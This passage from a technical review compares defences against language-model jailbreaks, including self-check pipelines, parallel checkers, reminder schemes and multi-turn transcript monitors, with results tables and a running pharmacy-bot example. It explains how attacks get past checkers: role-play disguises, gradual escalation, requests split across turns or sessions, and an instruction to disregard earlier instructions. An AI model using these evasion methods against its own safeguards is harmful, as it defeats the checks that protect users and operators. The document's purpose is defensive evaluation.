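If the exchange is sent as real messages, the last one is the assistant's refusal. Some APIs would make the model continue that refusal, while others would start a new reply or reject the request. Continuing the refusal does not seem to explain the sixteen zeros. It would make a model look safe against any attack, but it would also stop the model from answering harmless questions, which did not happen. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 9.0%.

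The researchers therefore probably pasted the exchange into the user's message as text, after the query. The message would then contain two requests, one already answered, and the model would have to respond to the other. It might do so for a mathematics problem but copy the refusal for a harmful query. That would be useful, but implicit fine-tuning would explain little of it.

A control that puts a harmless question and answer in the same place would help to settle this. If it also stopped most attacks, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. Whatever the result, a developer who wants to use SafeEnd should read the transcripts for ordinary questions to check that the model answers the user's request and doesn't, for example, tell a pharmacy customer to follow security guidelines.

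### The table, the baselines and the attackers

The headline figure of 63.5% may come from attacks with more than the 32 examples the researchers report. They label all the results in their main table as coming from 32-example attacks, including 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. But in their text on longer attacks, Llama-3.1-8B reaches its maximum of 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen2.5-7B rises from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The simplest explanation is that the table contains each model's worst result over all lengths, under the wrong label. The table would then overstate how well short attacks work on undefended models, but SafeEnd's benefit would still hold, because the ASR with the defence stayed at about 4% or less at every length.

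The comparison with ICD is reasonable, though not exact. Wei and colleagues tested ICD with one or two refusals, while Chen and colleagues used ten. The extra refusals made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where the ASR was 55.0% with ten refusals at the front and 58.0% with SafeEnd's one refusal in the same position. This agrees with the result for the 20 refusals on Claude 2.0.

The comparison with Goal Prioritization is not reasonable. The original defence uses a single prompt and one call. The version that Chen and colleagues tested generates five candidate answers and ranks them, which adds 7.5 seconds to each reply, and they cite a paper on the instruction hierarchy as its source. Its ASR of 52.0% on Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not evidence about the defence that Zhang and colleagues designed. Chen and colleagues also left out the most obvious competitor, a written warning after the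 query, which had worked very well on Claude 2.0.

None of the attacks used knowledge of the appended exchange. Crescendo and X-Teaming adapt to the model's replies, so they had some chance of working around its refusals, but they had no information about what caused those refusals and no opportunity to practise against it. The exchange is short, public and identical for every user, so an attacker who expects it can write a query that takes it into account. Chen and colleagues list tests against more adaptive attackers as future work.

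## What does it add to make a model check the request or its own answer?

Safety instructions and example refusals rely on the model to detect harm while it writes a reply. A self-check makes detection a separate task, done in its own turn or API call. The table lists the main designs and how each handles a single message.

| Method | Steps, in order | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Intention Analysis | State the request's purpose; answer in the same conversation | Two |
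| Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation | Imagine attacks the request could belong to; plan a defence against each; answer | Three |
| SelfDefend | Answer, while a second instance of a model screens the request | Two, in parallel |
| LLM Self Defense | Draft an answer; judge in a separate call whether the draft is harmful | Two |
| Backtranslation | Draft an answer; infer the request from the draft; try answering the inferred request | Three |
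| Self-refinement | Draft an answer; criticise it; revise it | Three or more |
| DoubtProbe | Answer, while four other calls examine the request | Five, partly in parallel |

A model asked to check for harm may recognise harm that it would miss while answering. The checker has one narrow question to answer, whereas a model responding to the user also has to be helpful, follow the requested format and perhaps stay in character. A check in a separate call also starts without any earlier turns in which the user gave the model a persona or got it to agree to something. But a checker that judges the request still has to read it, including any text the attacker wrote to mislead the checker.

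### Stating the request's purpose

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful question in an elaborate scenario. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024; not the Goal Prioritization team) argued that the scenario distracts the model from the question. It proposed making the model state what the user wants before answering.

Suppose a visitor asks the pharmacy bot to play a character in a crime drama who explains how to forge a prescription. In the first turn, the application puts an instruction before this message that tells the bot to identify the request's essential intention, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer yet. The bot replies that the visitor wants to know how to forge a prescription. In the second turn, the application sends the whole exchange back and tells the bot to answer the original message within its safety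 rules. The visitor sees only the second reply.

The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, averaged over five kinds of attack for the first two models and four for the others. "Request check" is a simpler defence in which the model only judges whether the request is harmful.

| Model | No defence | Request check | Self-Reminder | ICD | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
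| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.8% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 29.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 10.1% for DeepSeek comes from the rates for the four individual attacks, because the published average of 8.06% divides their sum by five.

Intention Analysis did best on every model, but it was far ahead only on Vicuna. On the other three models, Self-Reminder came within two percentage points of it with a single call. The scoring may also have favoured Intention Analysis. For most attacks, the researchers checked responses against a list of refusal words that included "illegal" and "unethical". A model that has just discussed legality and ethics is likely to use those words even if it goes on to comply. But for role-play attacks, the researchers used a judge model that agreed with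 human labels about 96% of the time, and the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B still fell from 48.4% to 3.4%.

### Is it the analysis that helps?

Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random tokens before the second turn. Even when they replaced every one, fewer than 10% of the role-play attacks succeeded. Correct intentions stopped more attacks, but much of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on the analysis. They credit the two-turn format. A simpler explanation is that the second turn puts a safety reminder after the attack and immediately before the reply, where warnings and refusals had worked well in several other experiments. Testing that reminder without the first turn would distinguish the two explanations.

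The study supports the idea that recognising harm is easier than refusing it. On one collection of disguised requests, most models stated an intention more than 90% of the time, but without a defence they answered safely only about 30% of the time. The researchers counted an analysis as successful if it began with the required phrase, because they had found that a correct analysis then followed. Recognition wasn't always enough to prevent harmful answers. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B both stated the intention of nearly every request, but Vicuna-7B then gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them and MPT-30B to about 19%.

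A version that needs only one call puts both steps into a single instruction. On the same collection, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna-13B from 65.4% to 1.1%, as low as with two turns. On ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, it reduced the ASR only from 45.8% to 39.0%, whereas two turns reduced it to 6.1%. Small models seem to need the two steps in separate turns.

An attacker can also override the instruction to analyse the request, like any other instruction. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested Intention Analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and found it weak against complex jailbreaks, including automatically evolved role-play prompts. In one failure of the one-call version, the user told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and take on a new role, and the model skipped the analysis.

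### Imagining an attack first

Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, which Rashid, Dasu and colleagues present in *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models* (2026), first has the model invent three scenarios in which the request could be part of an attack. In a second step the model devises a response to each scenario, and in a third it answers the original request in light of the scenarios and responses. The model doesn't have to work out what the user really wants. The researchers argue that the scenarios need not be right, because thinking about any attack makes the model more careful.

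The test of the method used 20,000 jailbreak prompts, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The comparison included PARDEN, in which the application asks the model to repeat its draft answer and withholds that answer if the model declines. The table shows the share of attempts that produced unsafe answers and the share that got a one-sentence refusal with no explanation.

| Defence | GPT-4o, unsafe | GPT-4o, bare refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku, unsafe | Claude 3.5 Haiku, bare refusal |
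|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 88.3% | 10.5% | 71.4% |
| PARDEN | 2.9% | 93.3% | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | 3.3% | 93.7% | 7.4% | 83.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 1.0% | 97.4% | 3.4% | 90.8% |
| Scenario Extrapolation | 0.7% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Scenario Extrapolation was only slightly safer than Intention Analysis on these two models. The methods differed mainly in how the model declined. With Scenario Extrapolation, it usually explained the problem and offered related help, which would suit a pharmacy customer whose question merely sounded suspicious. The method had more room to improve safety on open models, where it cut the unsafe share from 62.4% to 3.2% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 79.5% to 6.0% on Gemma-2-27B.

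Some of the benefit may come from thinking for longer. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions rose from 74.4% to 92.5%, and it also did better on a general knowledge test, where there was no attack to anticipate. But longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer. Qwen3-8B was much easier to jailbreak in its reasoning mode than without it, so the subject of the reasoning probably matters. A control in which the model spends the same number of steps on something unrelated to safety would help to separate the effect of the subject from that of the length.

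Combining the first two steps into one call weakened the defence. In the extended version of the study, *Trust Me, I Can Handle It* (Rashid, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this change raised the unsafe share on GPT-4o from 0.7% to 2.9%, which was still less than half the undefended rate.

### Screening the request in parallel

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses one model instance to answer the user's message as usual and another to screen it. The application sends the message to both at once and holds back the answer until the screening is finished. The idea comes from the shadow stack, a protected second copy of a program's return addresses that exposes tampering with the first.

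In the pharmacy example, the bot starts writing its scene about forged prescriptions. Meanwhile, the checker receives the visitor's message between two markers, with an instruction to quote any part that violates safety policy or shows an intention to jailbreak, and otherwise to answer "No". If the checker quotes the words about forging a prescription, the application discards the scene and sends a refusal. For an ordinary question, the checker writes only "No", so the visitor rarely waits longer.

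Wang and colleagues tried this direct prompt and an "intent" prompt, which includes two worked examples and has the checker summarise the request's true purpose, then judge the summary. Two instances of the same model served as answerer and checker. An attack succeeds against the whole system only if it gets past both. The rates below are averages over seven kinds of attack.

| Model and checking prompt | Past the answering model | Past the checker | Past both |
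|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 75% | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 75% | 38% | 28% |
| GPT-4, direct | 35% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4, intent | 35% | 17% | 11% |

GPT-4 was much better at spotting attacks than at resisting them, as the argument for a narrow question predicts. GPT-3.5 was worse at spotting them with the direct prompt but improved greatly when it had to state the purpose first. The same step made GPT-4 slightly less reliable, so a developer has to test the wording of a check on the model that will run it. These are old models, and the researchers scored most answers by looking for refusal words, but they used the same scoring for every version.

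### Checking the draft

An application can also check the model's answer before showing it to the user. LLM Self Defense passes the draft answer to a model in a separate call, with an instruction to classify it as harmful or harmless, and the application blocks the draft if the model classifies it as harmful. The draft often shows what the user wanted more clearly than the request does. For example, a request for a fictional scene may sound innocent even though the resulting draft explains how to forge a prescription.

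Zhang and colleagues included LLM Self Defense in their comparisons on Vicuna-7B, where it reduced the ASR of transferred token strings from 83.0% to 24.0%, of role-play prompts from 48.4% to 31.3%, and of another collection of disguised requests from 70.0% to 53.2%. Asking the same question about the request instead of the draft answer reduced these rates to 13.0%, 19.0% and 58.1%, respectively. Checking the draft therefore worked better only against the third attack.

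Results for Vicuna-13B don't show which check is better, because the study gives two very different rates for the request check against role-play attacks, 7.2% in one place and 53.9% in another. Vicuna is also a poor judge by current standards. PARDEN's results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that even stronger models make mistakes with some checks on the draft.

Backtranslation uses the draft to strip away the attacker's wording. After the pharmacy bot writes its scene, a second call gives a model only that scene and asks it to infer the request that produced it, which might be "Explain how to forge a prescription." The application sends this plain request to the bot in a third call. If the bot refuses, the application discards the scene and refuses the visitor's original message. Otherwise, it releases the scene. The bot doesn't have to recognise the crime drama as a disguise, because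 the inferred request leaves it out.

This approach fails if the draft is too vague to reveal its purpose, or if the bot would answer the request even when it is stated plainly. It can also refuse a customer's harmless request when the second call infers a more harmful one.

Self-refinement is meant to repair a harmful draft rather than block it. The model writes an answer, criticises it for harm and then rewrites it, and the application can repeat the last two steps. One round takes three calls, and each further round adds two. If a customer asks about a medicine and the draft includes a dangerous dose, the bot could correct the dose and keep the rest of the answer, which a simple block would discard. But the model has to find the harm in its own draft and remove all of it, and if its criticism is vague, it may only add a warning above the same instructions.

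None of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, Rashid and colleagues, or Yin and colleagues included backtranslation. The closest method to self-refinement was Moral Self-Correction, which Zhang and colleagues also tried on Vicuna-7B. Answering with it took about three times as long as answering without a defence, and it let through 25% to 49% of attacks, roughly the same as LLM Self Defense.

### DoubtProbe and a common test

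DoubtProbe, which Yin and colleagues published in June 2026, adds an indirect check to a direct one. It is meant for requests whose harmful content is scattered through code, symbols or several separate parts. Its indirect check has three steps:

1. One call breaks the request into labelled blocks of content.
2. A second call sees only those blocks and writes the request out again.
3. A third call compares the original with the blocks and the rewritten version, and objects if important content has gone missing.

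A fourth call judges the original request directly, in parallel with these steps. The application refuses the request if either check objects.

The first call doesn't have to interpret a disguised request correctly. If the disguise causes it to leave something out, the second call can't restore it, and the gap may show up in the comparison. Yin and colleagues prove a simple version of this: if two different requests produce the same blocks, no rewriting based on the blocks alone can reliably preserve the difference. This is true of any summary, however, so only testing can show whether harmful requests lose more than harmless ones.

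The researchers compared DoubtProbe with other defences on Qwen2.5-72B, using the same judges and fixed attacks for each. The first column of results gives the average ASR over nine collections of attacks. The next four give the ASR on individual collections, and the last gives the average share of harmless requests refused on two further collections.

| Defence | Nine-collection average | Role-play | Random search | PAIR | Code | Harmless requests refused |
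|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 42.8% | 83.0% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| ICD | 20.1% | 42.1% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| SelfDefend, direct | 14.5% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 19.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 11.4% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 24.4% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 8.7% | 37.4% | 4.0% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 32.6% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
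| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

An extra call doesn't guarantee a better defence. SelfDefend's direct prompt did worse on average than Self-Reminder, and Goal Prioritization, which uses a single call, beat both versions of SelfDefend. DoubtProbe did best on average and refused fewer harmless requests than any of the others except ICD and the undefended model. On PAIR it did one point worse than Goal Prioritization, a difference of one prompt out of 82.

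Yin and colleagues also ran the two checks separately. The direct check alone had an average ASR of 6.0%, the same as Goal Prioritization, but refused 1.3% of harmless requests, compared with 5.4% for Goal Prioritization. This is probably the best estimate here of what a well-worded separate check adds to a good prompt, which is fewer refusals of harmless requests with about the same protection.

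The indirect check alone had an average ASR of 10.8%. It cut the average over four collections of automatically optimised prompts from 26.3% to 3.8%, and the ASR on code from 15.2% to 0.4%. The direct check lowered the ASR on the optimised prompts further, to 1.5%, but left it at 8.7% on code. In the hardest code category, 96.9% of attempts succeeded with no defence, 56.0% with Goal Prioritization and 0.2% with the full system. The indirect check barely affected role-play attacks, which are written in ordinary prose and still work after being taken apart and rewritten. Their ASR was 42.3% with this check alone and 42.8% with no defence.

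This makes DoubtProbe's own result on role-play hard to explain. The direct check alone left an ASR of 32.6%. Of the 390 role-play prompts, the indirect check had stopped only about two that would otherwise have succeeded, so adding it should have lowered the rate to about 32.1% at best, but the reported figure is 24.9%. Differences between runs may explain the gap, since a model or judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If the figure were 32.1%, the nine-collection average would be about 4.1%, still the lowest in the table.

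The pattern was similar with Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen. DoubtProbe cut the average from 38.7% to 4.4% but refused 4.6% of harmless requests. The harmless collections were mostly short instructions, so a developer whose users paste in long programs or documents would need to test whether the indirect check wrongly flags requests as deceptive when detail is lost.

### When the model and the checker fail together

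A checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the answering model. If the two failed independently, the share of attacks that got past both would be the product of their separate failure rates. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 with the direct prompt can be used to test whether the failures are independent.

| Attack | Past the model | Past the checker | Past both, if independent | Past both, measured |
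|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in Bengali | 8% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Puzzler, which gives only clues to the request | 90% | 27% | 24% | 26% |
| PAIR | 33% | 11% | 4% | 10% |

For the first two attacks, the checker's failures and the model's look independent. For PAIR, ten of the 11 prompts that got past the checker also got past the model, compared with about four if the failures were independent. PAIR rewrites requests, and wording that makes a request look innocent to the checker probably makes it look innocent to the model too. Some of the rewritten requests may also have become so mild that answering them did little harm, which scoring by refusal words would not detect. In either case, a developer who multiplies the two failure rates would overestimate the protection.

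Using a different model as the checker may help, but only if it recognises different things. Both models may have learned from similar text and so share a weakness. A check also covers only the harms named in its question. Even a highly capable checker would pass the planted cough syrup recommendation if it were asked only about dangerous content.

A checker may also miss a harmful request that is split into pieces that look harmless separately, as in DrAttack, another of the attacks in the SelfDefend study. GPT-3.5 missed all of these attacks with the direct prompt and 86% with the intent prompt, while GPT-4 with the direct prompt missed 5%. All the pieces were in the message, so the stronger model could put them together. A checker that receives only the latest message cannot do that when the harm is spread over several turns. Checking the draft helps when the answer combines the pieces,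 but not when each answer contains only a fragment of the harmful content.

### Attacks on the whole system

An attacker who knows about a check can try to write a message that gets past both the check and the answering model. Yin and colleagues tested the complete DoubtProbe system on Qwen2.5-72B against three automated attackers that revised their prompts in response to the defended system. The attackers received the application's blocking decisions and any answers it released, but not the checkers' reasoning. Out of 100 harmful goals, LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreaks, succeeded on 4, PAIR on 10, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts over many generations, on 22. PAIR's fixed prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, but the two tests are not directly comparable.

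Wang and colleagues attacked SelfDefend's checker directly, with access to its weights, using optimised token strings and instructions to ignore its task. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports that the checkers withstood adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injections. But these checkers were Llama 2 models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose on GPT-4's verdicts, so the result doesn't carry over to a general model that a developer prompts to act as a checker.

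Rashid and colleagues also ran PAIR against Scenario Extrapolation. They argue that an attacker who knows the method still can't remove its reasoning steps, because the application makes those calls whatever the user writes. That is true, but the first and last steps include the user's message, so an attacker can still try to influence what the model writes in them. The main tests of Intention Analysis and LLM Self Defense used attacks that apparently weren't designed to get past either check.

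## Do these defences last through a long conversation?

Most of the tests so far gave the model a single message and judged a single reply. As a conversation grows longer, instructions given at the start can lose their influence, even when the user means no harm. Researchers call this instruction drift. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over many messages, none of which looks harmful on its own.

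### Drift without an attacker

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To measure drift from the system prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question and had a short program score the new answer, for example by detecting its language. Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5, both now obsolete, drifted significantly within the eight rounds. Llama also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it could infer only from that chatbot's messages.

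Newer models drift too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models largely kept to a 300-word limit when they received a whole task at once, but often broke it when the task arrived over several turns. In *SEQUOR* (2026), Canaverde, Alves and colleagues gave 11 models rules about style and format taken from real chats, then asked each model 50 questions in a row. When models had one rule to follow from the first turn, their accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn. When they received three rules one after another, it fell by 63%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by at most 12% with one rule and 40% with accumulating rules.

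Part of this loss may have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the rule, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. But accuracy still fell by 27% in another version of the test, where every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent models in any of these tests, along with two open models. Each played a student with ADHD in 28-turn conversations, and judge models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

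That is a steep fall, but playing an inattentive student is also very different from how a chat assistant usually behaves. If drift mainly returns a model to its default behaviour, a rule that agrees with its training should last longer than one that doesn't. The pharmacy bot might then keep refusing to help with forged prescriptions long after it has stopped following its instruction not to favour a brand of cough syrup. None of these studies compared the two kinds of rule.

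### Dilution, and rules the model can still recite

Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. As the conversation grows, the model has more text to attend to besides the system prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the model had simply spread its attention evenly over all the text, that share would have declined smoothly, so the growing length of the conversation can't be the full explanation.

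Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading more directly in small models. The experiment placed the same long text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal states along it. After *t* tokens, the difference between the two runs had shrunk roughly in proportion to

*t*^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7.

If α is 0.6, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to a quarter of its size. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt made models follow it better, but also made them echo it. The experiment kept the later text fixed, whereas in a real chat the model's own replies carry some of the prompt's influence forward. For example, after a bot has answered in French five times, its context contains five examples of answering in French.

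Models can also break rules that they can still restate accurately. In Kruthof (2026), *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty and more components. After each of the first five turns, the model also had to restate the constraints in a separate call. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many of the proposals no longer complied. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, GPT-5.4 restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one in 7.9% of runs, the lowest share of the seven models. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest, at 93.4%.

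Those shares depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, and Opus rated most of the failures as stretches rather than clear violations. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-reply proposals they checked and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Pressure also lowered adherence by about a third of a point on a four-point scale, compared with the same number of turns in which the user only said "Continue". A customer who keeps asking for slightly more can therefore make a bot follow a rule less closely, even when the bot could still recite it.

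### Escalation on purpose

Attackers apply that kind of pressure deliberately in multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo and X-Teaming. These attacks could succeed because of the conversation's length or because of the way it develops.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied drift, compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, and building up to it from safe, related topics. Conversations using the second and third methods were of similar length. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

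| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added 2 to 6 percentage points, and escalation added 39 to 62. A second experiment kept the number of turns constant and changed only the preparatory questions. On Llama-3, the final ASR was 82% with questions of increasing severity, 48% with questions in random order and 46% with only mild questions. On two Vicuna models, however, mild questions worked just as well as increasingly severe ones. Gradual escalation seems to matter most against models that are harder to jailbreak.

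A developer's own rules can also fail under multi-turn attack. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on custom behavioural policies and counted only the most serious violations. GPT-4o's violation rate was 0.2% for single messages, 0.1% in simple multi-turn conversations and 25.1% against a modified version of X-Teaming, an automated attacker. For Qwen3-32B, the three rates were 1.0%, 0.3% and 74.4%. The attacker had five strategies for each behaviour and needed only one to work, so part of the increase comes from extra tries. The low rates in simple conversations suggest that extra turns alone did little to make these two models break the rules.

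Human testers are also good at multi-turn attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by human testers and published by Scale AI. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that such testers achieved an attack success rate above 70% against defences that had kept the rate for automated single-message attacks below 10%.

These rates cannot be ranked against each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published results for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. *MT-JailBench* (2026) held such conditions fixed and found that changing the judge alone substantially changed the measured success, since judges differ on how much partial progress counts as success. The models are also dated, so the results for GPT-4o are weak evidence of how often escalation would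 work on the best models of late 2026.

### Four remedies for a developer

The application sends the whole conversation with every call, so a developer can change or inspect all of it each time.

| Remedy | What it can address | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rules | Instructions that have lost influence | Harm that the model doesn't recognise, since a reminder detects nothing |
| Check the whole transcript | A request spread over one conversation | A request spread over several conversations |
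| Keep a summary of intent and warning signs | Earlier signs of risk, including from past conversations if the application stores them | Details that looked unimportant when the model wrote the summary |
| End or reset the conversation | Context that an attacker has built up | The same person starting again |

### Repeating the rules

Leins and colleagues compared a two-sentence reminder to stay in character with a repeat of the full persona prompt. The short reminder slowed the drift by 22% to 27%, and the full prompt slowed it by 35% to 38%. *Omni-Life* (2026) reports a similar advantage for detailed reminders in a very different setting, live video assistants that must speak up when something happens. All five models tested missed fewer events with the full task restated every second than with a general reminder, though for one model the difference was a single event.

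The effect of a reminder wears off quickly. In the persona study, the application added each reminder for a single reply and then removed it. Scores rose by 0.8 points on average over intervals in which the full prompt reappeared and fell by 5.2 over intervals without it. The second figure includes the steep decline at the start of each conversation, which exaggerates the contrast, but the results still support repeating the rules at every turn.

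An application can repeat the rules without filling the context window by deleting the old copy each turn and putting a new one beside the latest message. If the rules take up 500 tokens, this adds only 500 tokens to each call, whereas leaving a copy in every user message puts 10,000 tokens of rules in a 20-turn conversation. Placing the rules beside the latest message also keeps them close to the reply, where warnings and example refusals worked well in several earlier experiments.

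Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder had no overall advantage over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. No method stopped the drift completely, but the most effective one slowed it by 87%, by having a second model read the recent conversation and write a specific correction. However, the second model received the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the same ratings determined the final score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from aiming the corrections at exactly what the judges measured.

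Drift may not need to stop completely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it. Li, Liu and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt helped most in later rounds, but that Llama-2's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell as they repeated it more often.

All of this evidence concerns personas, tasks and formats, not safety rules under attack. Kruthof's result is a reason for caution, because a reminder adds little if the model already knows the rule. Having models review the original constraints after the second and fourth turns helped only some of them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafeEnd, which places a refusal after the latest message, substantially reduced the success of attacks that work through the conversation's context, though that refusal is an example and not a restated rule.

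### Reading the whole transcript

To catch requests spread over several turns, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a check with a memory, which needs only extra model calls. One call rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk. A second looks for escalation over the conversation so far, and a third, which runs only in some cases, judges whether the model's latest reply could help someone do harm. A formula combines them:

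*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

*R* is the rating of the current message, and *H* combines the other two verdicts from the previous turn. If the message is obviously dangerous, *R* is 5 and the history adds nothing, because the message alone justifies a refusal. If the message looks harmless, *R* is 1 and the history counts in full. The program adds a penalty if *F* has not fallen over three turns. A medium score leads to a more guarded answer and a high score to a refusal. After one refusal, the application refuses every later message in the conversation.

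The researchers compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, by running each of those two separately at every turn. Tempest is an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. The ASR figures are for requests from HarmBench, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each system refused.

| Model and defence | X-Teaming ASR | Tempest ASR | Harmless questions refused |
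|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Checking each message separately was almost enough against Tempest, so some multi-turn attacks can be largely stopped without reading the conversation history. X-Teaming was much harder to stop this way. Some of THRD's advantage may come from its permanent refusal rather than from reading the history. Once THRD refused, an attacker could not try another approach in the same conversation, as they could with single-message defences such as PROACT.

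The lock is also the main risk to honest users. XSTest consists of single questions, so it can't measure how often THRD would wrongly shut down a long, harmless conversation. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses, interactions and lethal doses in turn might look like someone escalating towards a harmful request. THRD also judges a reply only after the user has received it, so this part of the check can make the next turn safer but can't withdraw a harmful answer.

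A developer could instead give an existing safety classifier the whole transcript. *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that such classifiers still ignore the order of the turns. The order made a large difference in the escalation experiments on Llama-3. A classifier trained on conversations can do better. The one in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) caught 92.1% of jailbreaks in a collection of 14,038 samples, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure would be much lower for a shop's help bot, because almost all of its conversations are harmless.

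Checking the full transcript at every turn also requires much more reading as the conversation grows. Over 50 turns of equal length, the checker reads 1,275 turns of text in total, compared with 50 if it checks only the newest turn each time.

### Summaries, limits and fresh starts

A running summary reduces that cost. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a compact record of how far the topic has moved, what the model has already disclosed and whether its refusals have become weaker. The pharmacy bot's record might show that a visitor has asked about prescription paper, doctors' signatures and pharmacists' checks at different points in the chat. If the model writing the record leaves out the first two questions because they seem trivial, the third will look harmless.

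The record of a single conversation doesn't reveal an attack spread over several. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe attacks in which someone sends harmless-looking parts of a task to separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere. To detect these attacks, the application has to link the sessions, which is difficult if visitors don't log in. An attacker can also retry in a new chat if the defender keeps no record of the last one.

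A developer can end a conversation after a refusal or after a fixed number of turns. In *MultiBreak* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased, so a limit should help. A bot that answers questions about opening hours rarely needs 50 turns. Clearing the history also puts the system prompt back next to the user's message. In the SEQUOR experiments, models recovered their initial accuracy when a new rule replaced an old one, even though the earlier conversation was kept. Accuracy then often declined faster than before.

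Resetting the conversation deletes the messages an attacker used to set up an attack, but it also deletes the evidence of the attempt. The application can keep a short safety record outside the chat and include it in the next call, though its developers then have to decide how long a suspicion should stay on a customer's record.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This example involves a vulnerable user rather than a hostile one, and the specific safeguard that fails was learned in training, not set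 by a system prompt.

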